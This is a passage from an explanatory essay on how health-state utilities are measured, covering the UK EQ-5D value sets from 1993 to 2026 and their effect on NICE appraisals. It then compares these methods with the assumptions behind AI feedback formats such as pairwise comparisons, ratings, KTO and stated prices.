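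|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, boards | 5.3% | 83% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Gamble, booklet | 4.4% | 88% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Trade-off, boards | 0.8% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.95 | −0.30 |
| Trade-off, booklet | 4.2% | 92% | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The trade-off with boards had significantly fewer missing answers than any other version. It also did best on logical order, but the difference was not significant. Its answers were significantly more stable between interviews than those from the gamble with boards or the trade-off with the booklet, but not those from the gamble with the booklet. The stability correlations come from only 25 to 37 people per version, all of whom said that nothing important had happened to them since the first interview.

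The group also tested the values against earlier research, which suggested that people with health problems would give higher values and that age, sex and employment would make no difference. All four versions roughly fit this pattern, so the test didn't help the group choose between them.

Dolan says that no clear winner emerged, with little to choose between the trade-off with boards and the gamble with the booklet. The group needed one method and chose the trade-off with boards. It also distrusted the booklets because people probably read the list from the top, where the most favourable offers were, which may have pushed their values up.

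These tests measure consistency rather than accuracy, so a person who valued every state 0.2 too low on both occasions would pass all of them. The rating scale did best on logical order, at about 95%, but the group had already excluded it on theoretical grounds.

The decision was close, but the numbers at stake were far apart. Take a treatment that moves patients from the worst state to one with moderate problems on most dimensions (22323). The median values imply a gain of 0.70 QALYs a year with the trade-off and boards, and 0.40 with the gamble and booklet. (Fewer than half of the people who used one of these versions also used the other, so the comparison is only rough.)

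### The 1993 survey and its value set

The group then used the trade-off with boards in a much larger survey. Between August and December 1993, 92 interviewers spoke to 3,395 adults, 64% of those they tried to reach at eligible addresses. The survey covered 43 states, made up of 42 profiles from the three-level EQ-5D and being unconscious, and each person valued 13 of them. Seventeen of the 43 states had an average value below that of being dead.

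In *Modelling valuations for health states* (1997), Dolan estimated values for the other profiles. The calculation for the profile 11223 shows how the formula works:

| Deduction | Amount |
|---|---|
| Any problem at all | 0.081 |
| Some problems with usual activities | 0.036 |
| Moderate pain or discomfort | 0.123 |
| Extreme anxiety or depression | 0.236 |
| At least one dimension at the worst level | 0.269 |
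| **Utility** | **1 − 0.745 = 0.255** |

If the anxiety were moderate instead of extreme, the utility would be 0.689. More than half of the difference comes from the last deduction, which applies only once, no matter how many dimensions are at the worst level. The formula's estimates differed from the observed means by 0.039 on average.

After choosing a method, the group also had to decide whether to average the responses using the mean or the median. Economists usually prefer the mean because it reflects how strongly each person feels, while others argue that public policy should follow the median voter. The state with moderate problems on every dimension had a mean of 0.50 and a median of 0.63, and the worst state had a mean of −0.54 and a median of −0.65. Moving someone from the worst state to the moderate one therefore gains 1.04 QALYs a year with means and 1.28 with medians. Dolan calculated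 a value set from each, and the one based on means became standard.

The survey also cast doubt on one of the tests in the York comparison. It included ten times as many people, and age and sex did affect their values. Dolan's separate estimates for each group give the profile 11223 a utility of 0.34 for men under 60 and 0.12 for women aged 60 or over. The smaller study had probably missed such differences because it had too few people.

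Dolan was cautious about applying the weights to short illnesses, because every respondent had valued states lasting ten years. He also did not know how often a different value set would change a decision, and the few earlier studies had mixed results. Rosser and Kind thought many decisions about whole communities would not be sensitive to the values. But when Read and colleagues replaced standard gamble values with ratings in a decision about heart disease, the recommended treatment changed for 60% of patients.

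The same interviews could have produced a different national standard. In *Health state valuations from the general public using the visual analogue scale*, Gudex, Dolan and colleagues (1996) reported the ratings that people gave before the trade-offs, and intended these ratings as the basis for a set of public values too.

### What other institutions chose

According to Devlin (2010), most countries with an EQ-5D value set, including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and France, also used the time trade-off. Developers of other measures chose other methods.

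Researchers in Sheffield derived the SF-6D from a widely used health survey. Its original weights come from standard gambles with 611 members of the British public. Its worst state has a utility of about 0.3, while the worst EQ-5D state has a utility of −0.594 in Dolan's value set. The two questionnaires describe different worst states, so the method explains only part of the gap. Still, a funder who switched from the EQ-5D to the SF-6D would see far less benefit in treating the sickest patients.

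The Canadian developers of the Health Utilities Index combined two methods. They had people rate many health states on a scale, which is quick, and value a few of the same states with the standard gamble. They fitted a curve to the states valued both ways and used it to convert the remaining ratings into estimates of standard gamble utilities. Parkin and Devlin report that Torrance, Feeny and Furlong, who worked on the index, see this as the rating scale's main use. The York group considered a similar shortcut but could not find a stable relationship between the methods.

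The Global Burden of Disease studies estimate how much health the world's population loses to each disease. In the 1990s they used person trade-offs, and a panel of health professionals discussed their answers until they were consistent. In one question, the panel compared prolonging the lives of healthy people with prolonging those of people with a disability. Critics objected that this forced the panel to treat disabled people's lives as less worth saving.

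For the 2010 study, researchers used household surveys in five countries and an online survey to ask roughly 30,000 people which of two described people was healthier. This avoids the objection, because a person can be less healthy without having a less valuable life. The weights therefore measure how healthy people think a state is, rather than how much they would give up to avoid it. Such comparisons have no natural zero, so the researchers also had to ask questions about health programmes to fix the scale.

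### NICE's rule

NICE's *Modular update* on equality and health inequalities reproduces the rule that applies in England. Patients or their carers describe the patients' health. The values for those descriptions must reflect the preferences of a representative sample of the UK public, measured with a choice-based method. For adults, NICE prefers the EQ-5D.

"Choice-based" excludes the rating scale but not the standard gamble. NICE's preference for one questionnaire, and the value set it accepted for that questionnaire, narrowed the choice to the time trade-off. NICE prefers a single questionnaire mainly for consistency, because different methods produce different utilities and committees cannot always compare the results. It gave the same reason in an earlier guide for having a reference case.

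Consistency is a good reason to use one method, but it does not justify a particular choice, since a reference case built on the standard gamble would be just as consistent. Requiring one method does stop companies from picking whichever one favors their product. The maker of a drug that prolongs life without improving health would do best with the standard gamble, and the maker of a cure would do best with the rating scale.

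Using the same biased method every time does not make its bias harmless, because the errors do not cancel when treatments are compared. If a method sets the utility of a health state too high, it understates the benefit of curing people in that state and overstates the benefit of extending their lives. An institution that always uses such a method will consistently favour life-extending treatments over cures.

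The rule allows exceptions. Dawoud, Lamb and colleagues (2022), who worked at NICE, explain in *Capturing what matters* that companies may submit other analyses if they give their reasons. The evidence they reviewed suggested that the EQ-5D suits most conditions but may be inappropriate for hearing problems and works poorly for some eye diseases. They found seven past appraisals in which its suitability may have been a concern. In those appraisals, the committees preferred the EQ-5D whenever they had data from both it and another measure, and accepted other measures only when EQ-5D data were missing.

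Health economists usually chose comparability, even where the questionnaire was weak. Dolan points out that leaving an aspect of health out of a questionnaire amounts to giving it a value of zero. The EQ-5D has no question about hearing, so a treatment that restores hearing gains QALYs only if the patient also reports other improvements, such as less anxiety or fewer problems with usual activities.

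### Public values or patient values?

NICE's requirement for public values follows the York group's approach. Doctors have a broad view of illness, but Dolan argues that they already have a lot of power over health care. Patients know what a health state is like, but they might exaggerate if they thought their answers could affect their own treatment. He adds that the public includes people with health problems of their own. A third of the 1993 sample reported some pain or discomfort. Besides the usual argument that the public pays for the service, he notes that funding decisions mostly affect future patients. Even so, he regards the choice as ultimately political.

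The choice matters because patients often rate their own state more highly than the public does. In a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance, patients on home dialysis gave dialysis a higher utility than the general public did. Some of this difference may come from patients' knowledge, since people imagining dialysis may think only of the machine and forget the rest of the week. Some may also come from resignation, if patients stop expecting things they would still want if they could have them. A single utility number cannot separate these two effects. A health service has good reason to use the patients' knowledge, but it may not want to give a treatment less priority because patients have learned to live without it.

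Compared with the public's lower values, patients' higher values raise the estimated benefit of keeping people alive with a condition but reduce the estimated benefit of curing it, so they do not help patients in every respect.

Kahneman, one of the psychologists behind prospect theory, distinguished between the utility we infer from people's choices and experienced utility, which is how good or bad their lives feel as they live them. People who imagine losing the use of their legs concentrate on the loss, but people who have lived with it for years spend most of the day thinking about other things. Depression is harder to ignore. Dolan, who had estimated the British weights from trade-offs, later argued with Kahneman that health services should pay more attention to experience.

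Dolan (2011) used British and American surveys to derive weights for the EQ-5D and SF-6D from people's reported happiness, and compared them with weights from the time trade-off and the standard gamble. He concluded that the dimensions that matter most in those questionnaires may not be the ones that most affect people's lives. With happiness data, nobody has to imagine an illness. But the data usually come from rating scales, so they have some of the problems that led economists to prefer trade-offs. They may also miss things that people value for reasons other than happiness, since a cheerful person who cannot walk may still want very much to walk again.

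Sweden has gone furthest towards using patients' values. The agency that decides which medicines the state subsidizes prefers valuations by people who are in the health state being valued. Swedish researchers have built EQ-5D weights from tens of thousands of people's valuations of their own current health. In the time trade-off version of these weights, no state is valued as worse than dead. But very few people in the worst states take part in surveys, so the values for those states depend heavily on the statistical model and on answers from people in better health. The public's values for severe states have a similar limitation, because they come mostly from people who have never been in those states.

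### One's own health and other people's

In trade-offs and gambles, people say what they would want for themselves. Health services use the answers to decide between patients, which is a different question. Ruth might give up four of her ten years to avoid pain and still think that a health service should save lives before it treats pain.

Erik Nord, a Norwegian researcher, proposed testing the British weights against person trade-offs, which ask people directly about treating different groups. Dolan objected to using person trade-offs as a new gold standard. Someone who prefers to treat 10 very sick people instead of 30 mildly sick ones may care about how ill they are now, how ill they will be afterwards, how much each person gains or how many people benefit. The answer combines all of these, so it is hard to apply to any other decision. Dolan wanted to measure the value of health to individuals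 first, then decide separately how to distribute it.

The second step also depends on how researchers ask. They can ask people to imagine being an official whom the decision does not affect, or to choose between societies from behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member they will be. Johannesson and Gerdtham used a veil in 1996, with one group in each society getting more QALYs than the other. On average, people would give up one QALY in the better-off group to gain 0.45 in the worse-off group. Someone adding up QALYs in the usual way would reject that exchange because it lowers the total. Dolan did not know whether people would answer similarly if they imagined being an official.

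NICE now uses two steps of this kind. It values health states using answers to personal questions, then multiplies the QALYs gained in some severe conditions. OHE points out that these steps can have opposite effects. The 2026 weights tend to favour drugs that prolong life, but the severity multipliers gave end-of-life treatments less priority than the rule they replaced, which had favoured them. NICE justified both the weights and the multipliers by public preferences, but OHE's research suggests that the current multipliers do not match those preferences well.

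## What happened when England changed its quality-of-life weights?

NICE kept the weights from the 1993 survey until 2026, partly because an audit led it to reject the five-level value set that Devlin and colleagues released in 2016. It then waited years for a second value set. Under that set, some kinds of treatment look much better value for money and others much worse.

### The 2018 value set and its audit

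Devlin and colleagues published their weights in a journal in 2018. They used data from 996 randomly selected adults in England, combining each person's ten time trade-offs and seven choices between pairs of health states in a single statistical model. The share of health states rated worse than being dead fell from more than a third under the old weights to 5.1% under the new ones. The team warned that earlier evaluations might have overestimated the benefit of treating people in very poor health.

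The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent audit before NICE decided whether to use the weights. For the audit, Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020, *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*) obtained the raw answers and read 82 files of statistical code line by line. They pointed out that health agencies check the economic model behind each drug in detail but usually take the value set on trust, even though it affects all of those models.

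Many answers clustered at easy values. The trade-off allowed 41 answers, in steps of six months, yet 36% of people answered only in whole years and 31% used fewer than five different values for their ten states. Another pattern was that 16% valued at least two states at exactly 0 and none below 0. Some of them may have stopped at 0 to avoid the extra questions about states worse than dead.

The auditors also found illogical orderings, such as the 29% of people who gave at least one other state a lower value than 55555, the worst state. If ties count as errors too, 92% of people put at least one pair of states in the wrong order. People who said the task was difficult made most types of error less often. The auditors suspected that some of the others found it easy because they weren't trying.

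Van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues (2020), who produced the value set, replied in the same journal with *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England*. They argued that many of the "errors" could be real preferences. Someone may refuse to give up even six months of life to avoid slight problems with walking, and someone who puts 44444 at −1, the lowest value allowed, can't put 55555 any lower. And rounding to whole years barely affects an average if people round up about as often as down.

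The defenders used the usual definition of an inconsistency, which is narrower than the auditors', and found that 57% of people in the new study had at least one, compared with 75% in the 1993 survey. The auditors found the new study less consistent, with 47% of people valuing more than a fifth of their states inconsistently, compared with 24% in 1993. Neither comparison is entirely fair. The auditors counted ties, which are more likely when states differ by smaller steps. The defenders' count favours the new study because people in it valued fewer states and so had fewer chances to contradict themselves.

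Ties can't explain the 29% who valued another state below 55555. Van Hout and colleagues treated such answers as mistakes that cancel out, because the gaps between people's answers and the model's predictions were spread almost evenly around zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model was fitted to those same answers, so the gaps would tend to centre on zero even if most answers were too high.

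The two teams also disagreed about the model, which assumed three types of people who share one set of weights but multiply them by different amounts. Doubling all the weights and halving all the multipliers would give the same predictions, so the data cannot determine both. The auditors added a constraint to fix this and ran the calculation for 60,000 steps, but its values still did not stabilize. Van Hout and colleagues replied that the utilities are unaffected if different combinations give the same predictions, and that other models had produced similar results.

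The auditors said the model overvalues mild states, and the defenders replied that the average interview answers for the five mildest states gave no support for this. But for each of the five, the model's value is 0.05 to 0.08 higher than the average answer. Slight problems with walking have a value of 0.942 in the model and averaged 0.890 in the interviews. A cure would gain 0.058 QALYs a year on the first figure and 0.110 on the second. The defenders reasoned that mistakes near the top of the scale can only pull an average down, so the true value should be above it. That is plausible, but it means the averages cannot show which side is right.

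NICE and the department then asked four outside experts to advise independently on whether the data were likely to reflect the public's preferences and whether the model was good enough for policy, according to NICE's *Expert advice on the EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England* (2019). Fiebig (2019), in *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L*, thought that resolving the dispute would probably require "some sensible middle ground", and noted that some of the criticisms applied to such studies in general. NICE and its partners instead agreed to a new study, paid for by EuroQol, with results expected by mid-2021. Van Hout and colleagues found it ironic that NICE kept the 1993 weights in the meantime, since nobody had ever formally audited them.

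### The 2026 value set

Rowen and colleagues held their 1,200 interviews between January and September 2023, 1,102 of them by video call. Each person valued ten of the 102 health states with the composite time trade-off, and the value set uses only these trade-offs.

The researchers designed the study with the earlier dispute in mind. A quality control team from outside the study reviewed the plan, checked the data at several points fixed in advance and tested whether it could reproduce the modelling. The researchers also set their criteria for choosing between statistical models beforehand, so they could not simply pick the one whose weights they liked. (EuroQol, which licenses the questionnaire, paid for the study and had a seat on its steering group, alongside NICE, the health service and the government.)

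People could also mark answers they would reconsider, and the researchers left those out. This avoids much of the argument about ties and reversals, because the researchers no longer have to guess which odd answers are mistakes. A person who considers two states equally bad can leave the tie in place. However, someone who isn't paying attention may not notice a mistake the second time either.

The chosen model, a random-effects Tobit, allows for some people giving consistently higher values than others, and for answers piling up at the end of the scale because people could not go any further. According to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), a summary from the health economics society ISPOR, no single model could account for every feature of the data.

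### How the weights changed

Biz and colleagues compared the new weights with the old ones:

| | Old weights (three levels) | New weights (five levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of profiles | 243 | 3,125 |
| Best and worst values | 1 and −0.594 | 1 and −0.567 |
| Average value | 0.137 | 0.322 |
| Median value | 0.109 | 0.336 |

The two scales have nearly the same endpoints, but the typical health profile scores much higher on the new one. These averages count every possible profile once, including many that few patients ever have, so they exaggerate the difference for most patients. Biz and colleagues also converted the utilities from real evaluations, and almost all of them rose too. The lowest values rose most, which narrowed the range.

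The old formula deducts an extra 0.269 from any profile with at least one dimension at its worst level, which probably explains part of the difference. This deduction applies to 211 of the 243 profiles, and all but one of them have a value below 0.5.

The ranking of some health states also changed. Biz and colleagues matched each three-level profile to its closest five-level equivalent and found many pairs in which one state scores higher under the old weights and the other scores higher under the new ones. A treatment that moves patients from one state in such a pair to the other would gain QALYs under one set of weights and lose them under the other.

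NICE describes the new weights as a more accurate picture of what matters to people today. Anxiety or depression and usual activities now have more influence relative to the other dimensions. The British public may have come to take mental health more seriously, but the questionnaire also changed. The worst level of mobility used to be "confined to bed" and is now "unable to walk about", which is less severe. This milder worst level could reduce mobility's weight and so increase the relative weight of the other dimensions, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

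The interview method and the statistical model also changed between 1993 and 2023, so nobody can attribute the new values to any one of these causes. NICE cites research from other countries in which utilities changed substantially between older and newer value sets. But van Hout and colleagues report that British studies using the 1993 method soon afterwards could not reproduce the 1993 survey's wide range and many negative values, so some of the gap may come from that survey. The rejected 2018 weights were also higher and more compressed than the old ones, so the model chosen in 2026 is unlikely to be the whole explanation. To separate the causes, researchers would have to interview similar groups of people in the same year and change one thing at a time.

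### Why a compressed scale favours longer life

Suppose an illness has a utility of 0.50 without treatment and 0.80 with the best available drug, and new weights raise these to 0.65 and 0.85.

The drug improves patients' quality of life for ten years without prolonging their lives, and it costs £75,000 more than current care. With the old weights, it gains 3 QALYs (10 × 0.30) at £25,000 each. With the new weights, it gains 2 QALYs (10 × 0.20) at £37,500 each.

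A second drug does nothing for the symptoms but adds five years of life and costs £97,500. It adds 5 × 0.50, or 2.5 QALYs, under the old weights and 5 × 0.65, or 3.25 QALYs, under the new ones, so its cost per QALY falls from £39,000 to £30,000. Under NICE's current range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, the change in weights moves the first drug from inside the range to above it, and the second from above the range to inside it.

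The second drug benefits because the utility of living with the illness is now further from 0. The first drug loses because the utilities of the two states of illness are now closer together. When a drug both improves quality of life and extends life, these effects can cancel. Suppose a drug raises utility from 0.50 to 0.80 for one year under the old weights, then adds two more years at 0.80. It gains 0.30 + 1.60 = 1.90 QALYs. Under the new weights, those utilities become 0.65 and 0.85, so the drug gains 0.20 + 1.70 = 1.90 QALYs.

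### Re-running 39 decisions

Biz and two of the auditors of the 2018 value set, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, estimated how much the change would have mattered in practice. They took the economic models behind 39 decisions that NICE published between 2016 and 2024. Those models used utilities from the three-level questionnaire, so the team used a survey in which about 50,000 people had filled in both versions to predict what the five-level version would have given. They then put the converted utilities into the models and changed nothing else.

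| Type of treatment | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in ICER | Median change in ICER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, longer life | 11 | Mixed | Fell in 7, rose in 4 | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, better life only | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% | +58.8% |

Every cancer treatment gained QALYs, and every treatment in the last group lost them. The ICER rises by a larger percentage than QALYs fall because QALYs are in the denominator. If a treatment keeps 62.5% of its QALYs and costs the same, each QALY costs 1/0.625, or 1.6, times as much.

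The last group covered migraine, ulcerative colitis, psoriasis, sleep apnoea and five other conditions. NICE estimates that about a fifth of its recent appraisals were of this kind and 56% were for cancer.

The direction of these results is fairly secure. An earlier re-run of 20 appraisals with the 2018 weights gave the same pattern, and the pattern follows from the compression of the scale. The 61% is less certain because it comes from only 11 decisions, which the team chose to cover different kinds of treatment rather than to represent all of NICE's work. Biz and colleagues also had to leave confidential discounts out of their published figures, so the results do not show how many recommendations would have changed.

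A separate analysis looked at the extra weight that NICE gives to severe conditions, which depends on how many QALYs patients lose to their illness. If living with an illness is assigned a higher utility, patients lose fewer QALYs to it, and its treatments may get less extra weight, or none. The multiplier changed in only two of 57 decisions, one on spinal muscular atrophy in children and one on advanced bowel cancer. In both, it fell from 1.7 to 1.2, which cuts a treatment's weighted QALYs by 29%.

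The new weights also arrived in the same year as the higher cost-effectiveness threshold. With the median change, a cancer drug that cost £30,000 per QALY, the top of the old range, now costs £26,400, near the bottom of the new one. A drug that only improves quality of life goes from £20,000 per QALY, the bottom of the old range, to £31,760, in the upper half of the new one. The higher threshold partly offsets the second drug's loss and gives the first a further advantage.

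### Objections and adoption

NICE opened a consultation in April 2026. It argued that the new weights came from better and more recent data, and it did not treat their effect on particular treatments as a reason to reject them. This is defensible, because an institution that chose weights according to which drugs they favoured would have little reason to survey the public. But some patients stood to lose, and NICE had a legal duty to consider who they were.

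NICE reviewed its equality records for 39 appraisals of treatments that improve life without extending it, for conditions including multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and Parkinson's disease. It concluded that the change was likely to have a "disproportionate adverse impact" on some disabled people. It also acknowledged the potential for indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone disadvantages a protected group. People with cancer, which British law also counts as a disability, were likely to gain.

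NICE's remedy was to brief and train its committees. They could already accept evidence from other questionnaires, and could already be more flexible about cost when a treatment reduces health inequalities, so the remedy depends on their doing both more often.

NICE also expected that companies could solve much of the problem by lowering prices. Most of the treatments in the worst-affected group gained very few QALYs, so a small change in price could have a large effect on the ICER. The price cut needed depends on the cost of current treatment. If a new drug's QALY gain falls by 37%, its extra cost over current treatment must also fall by 37% to restore the old ICER. If the new drug costs £10,000 and current treatment costs £9,000, a price cut of £370 is enough. If current treatment costs almost nothing, the cut has to be about £3,700. NICE said it saw no reason in its confidential price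 data to expect a significant loss of access, but outsiders cannot check this.

On 27 August 2026 NICE confirmed the change in an interim methods statement. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), whose members sell both kinds of drug, responded the same week. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that the ABPI had tested 71 appraisals itself and found the same pattern as NICE. The ABPI warned that patients could lose access to some medicines or face new restrictions, and asked for close monitoring and further safeguards if that happened.

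Lamb expects the practical consequences to become clear only as new evaluations are completed. In its April proposal, NICE planned to use the new weights only for evaluations that started after the change, and not to reopen old recommendations just because the weights had changed. A new migraine drug could therefore face a stricter test than the drug already on the market did.

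## What does each feedback format assume about the people who answer?

Every formula in the health interviews assumed something about Ruth, for example that she values each year equally or takes probabilities at face value. The formulas AI developers use to turn answers into scores also make assumptions. Kaufmann and colleagues list ten kinds of feedback that people can give an AI system, including corrections and comments in plain language. The main sources of reward are comparisons, ratings, thumbs up or down, lists of written criteria, and rules written by a designer. Researchers have also tried asking people for prices.

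### Pairwise comparisons

A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual argument for this format is that people find it easy. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, give the example of a car passenger who can say which of two suspension settings is more comfortable but could not write a formula for comfort. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says comparisons are often more reliable than scores, but warns against treating the resulting reward as an absolute utility.

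The Bradley-Terry model uses how often people agree that one answer is better to estimate how strongly they prefer it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists call this formula the binary logit model. The model suits raters who share one standard of quality but sometimes misjudge, since they will make more mistakes when two answers are similarly good.

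This assumption fails when raters want different things. Suppose half of them strongly prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, and the other half strongly prefer the reverse. The two answers get equal scores, just as they would if nobody cared. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls the single shared reward a strong assumption. The economics survey adds that the model can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule nobody deliberately chose for weighing some people's wishes against others'.

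Agreement among raters is also a poor measure of how serious an error is. If 99 of 100 raters reject an answer because it recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, its score falls by exactly as much as if 99 of 100 had rejected it for a spelling mistake. It falls by less if some raters don't notice the dose.

### Comparing behaviour

In research on games and robots, people often compare short clips of behaviour instead of texts. The standard formula adds up the rewards within each clip and assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this assumption fails. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has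 happened in it, but most people would prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues proposed a model of preferences based on regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. The chance that a person prefers one clip to another depends on the difference in regret between them. The model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when they know little about the task.

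To compare the formulas, the researchers taught people a delivery game with rewards in dollars and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret formula gave the choices people actually made a typical probability of about 57%, a modest improvement over 54% for the summed rewards and 50% for guessing. Because the researchers had set the game's rewards themselves, they could check the rewards they inferred from people's preferences against the true ones, which health economists can't do because they have no known true values.

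Later work has changed both the question and the formula. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reworded the question to try to make people's answers fit a chosen formula. Asking about the change in expected outcome led to better rewards, but asking about regret did not do so consistently. *SP3O* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that people understand what the system's current behaviour will lead to, but not necessarily what the best behaviour would be. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to text, assuming that raters compare an answer with a better one they can imagine.

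### Numerical ratings

A rater, who today is often another language model, gives an answer a mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this method as a baseline and rescaled the marks to run from 0 to 1:

reward = (mark − 1) / 9

Like the health rating scale, the formula assumes that the steps between ratings are equal. It also assumes that a 7 means the same thing for every prompt and from every rater. The health studies give reason to doubt both assumptions, because a health state's rating depended on which other states were placed on the same line.

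The training method can remove some of these differences. Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO, a popular method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt. The standard version takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for that prompt and divides by the spread, so a judge who is generous on one prompt and strict on another does no harm. But the division also discards information about which prompts matter most. Marks of 8, 8, 8 and 9 produce the same training signal as marks of 1, 1, 1 and 10, so a trivial improvement on one prompt can count as much as a vital one on another. This happens with any reward, even one based on perfect cardinal judgements.

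### Thumbs up or down

A chatbot user can press a button to say whether an answer was good. The user isn't comparing two answers, so the developer has to assume that users have roughly the same standard for a good one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train models on this kind of feedback using prospect theory, which economists have used to correct health utilities.

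KTO has no separate reward model. It starts with *r*, the logarithm of how much likelier the model has become to give a particular answer since training began. The reference point *z* is an estimate of the average shift across the model's possible answers. Training tries to raise these values:

liked answer: λ_D × S(β × (r − z))

disliked answer: λ_U × S(β × (z − r))

S is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry model, and β controls how quickly it flattens. Changes near the reference point have the most effect, as in prospect theory, and the two λs set how much weight liked and disliked answers each get.

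KTO borrows its general shape from prospect theory but doesn't measure anyone's attitude to losses. By default, it weights liked and disliked answers equally, with no loss aversion. When there are more of one kind, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend adjusting the weights so that liked answers count 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as disliked ones, the reverse of loss aversion. They chose that range because it gave better test results, and suggest that giving disliked answers more weight may work better for preventing toxic output. The weights therefore reflect what the developer wants from the model. KTO also defines a "gain" as a change in the model's probabilities, which the user who pressed the button never sees.

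Lipman and colleagues used prospect theory to take loss aversion out of people's answers, whereas KTO builds the theory's general shape into training.

In 2024 KTO matched or beat DPO, a popular method that trains directly on comparisons, for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. For much of that evidence, the researchers split comparisons into separate labels, counting the preferred answer as liked and the other as disliked. They called this assumption naive because both answers may be good.

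KTO left out probability weighting because people do not see all the answers a model might give. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added it in *Humanline*. They could not measure how people perceive the probabilities of so many possible outputs, so they assumed the same distortion as in gambles for money. Their method let models learn from older, cheaper data without losing performance, but this does not show that chatbot users distort probabilities in this way. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapted the prospect-theory approach to safety in control tasks.

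### Stated prices

A price can express how much better one answer is than another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that training needs this information and prove that comparisons alone cannot always identify the best model.

The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. Model A gives the better medical advice and model B writes the better poem. Two hypothetical developers, Anna and Ben, agree on which response is better for each prompt, but Anna cares more about medicine and wants model A, while Ben cares more about poetry and wants model B. Their comparisons are identical, so a method that uses only comparisons must select the same model for both, which will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because Anna and Ben would agree on those too.

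The proof assumes that each comparison always gets the same answer. In practice answers vary, and *ResponseRank* (2025) explains how the pattern of raters' choices can carry information about strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so nobody can see how often raters would agree. This overstates the problem, because a reward model can learn from many similar pairs. But their other objection, about the spelling mistake and the medical error, still holds. Raters may be almost unanimous about both, and then even unlimited data on how often they agree would not distinguish the two.

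Their alternative is to ask raters to pick the better answer and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The model then learns scores whose differences match the prices as closely as possible:

score of better answer − score of worse answer = stated price

The formula counts an improvement worth $5 five times as much as one worth $1, which assumes that $5 is worth five times as much as $1 to the rater. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each rater's prices by the spread of those prices. This assumes that a typical improvement matters equally to everyone. Averaging Ruth's utilities with her neighbour's required a similar assumption.

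Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, put a value on the difference between two chatbot answers for more than 25,000 pairs. They said that adding a price took about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer. For some of the data, the unit was a reference improvement worth 1 instead of money. On that scale, a proper explanation of data structures was worth 6.34 more than a stray error message, and a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13 more than a chatty one.

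Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the prices and another on the comparisons, and used both to predict prices for new pairs. The model trained on prices had a 55.92% lower mean squared error, so the prices were not just noise. But this does not show that they measure importance, because the test used the prices as the standard. If the labellers had offered more money for longer answers, the model trained on prices would still have predicted prices better.

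Another of their arguments against Bradley-Terry is weaker. They say the formula implies that prices should follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, and that the real prices have a sharper peak and fewer extreme values. But the formula describes how raters' choices vary for a given pair, and does not predict how large the gaps should be across thousands of different pairs.

A smaller experiment provides better evidence. The two models differed on only three prompts, so the labellers could judge each model as a whole. In 401 cases, training on prices favoured the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, and training on comparisons did so 83% of the time. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where prices were right 92% of the time and comparisons 33%. Both count as right if the labeller liked the models equally. The labellers' judgements of whole models were at least separate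 from the prices. However, the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the difference.

They also trained full-size chatbots. On new pairs, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time for prices and 51.1% for comparisons. Weighting each pair by its price raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on prices did better on differences of substance and worse on differences of style, as its designers intended. On Arena-Hard, it won 5.9% of contests against GPT-4, compared with 3.8% for training on comparisons. In a simulation, it produced 50% more reward than training on comparisons, but the simulated raters reported the true size of every improvement, which real people cannot do.

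All of the payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that real and hypothetical payments are not very different, although economists have long known that people tend to overstate what they would pay. If a labeller doubles every price, dividing by the spread of their prices removes the error. A more serious problem is that stated prices often rise too slowly as the benefit grows. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, fixing a medical error is worth 100 and a minor improvement is worth 0.2. A labeller who is used to entering amounts between $1 and $10 would shrink that ratio from 500 to 10.

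The Dutch students who priced health states with their monthly budgets put pairs with an obvious order the wrong way round about half the time. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers had an easier task, since they saw both answers together and chose the better one before pricing the difference. Even so, agreement between labellers was only about 67% in a small check.

### Does anyone use gambles?

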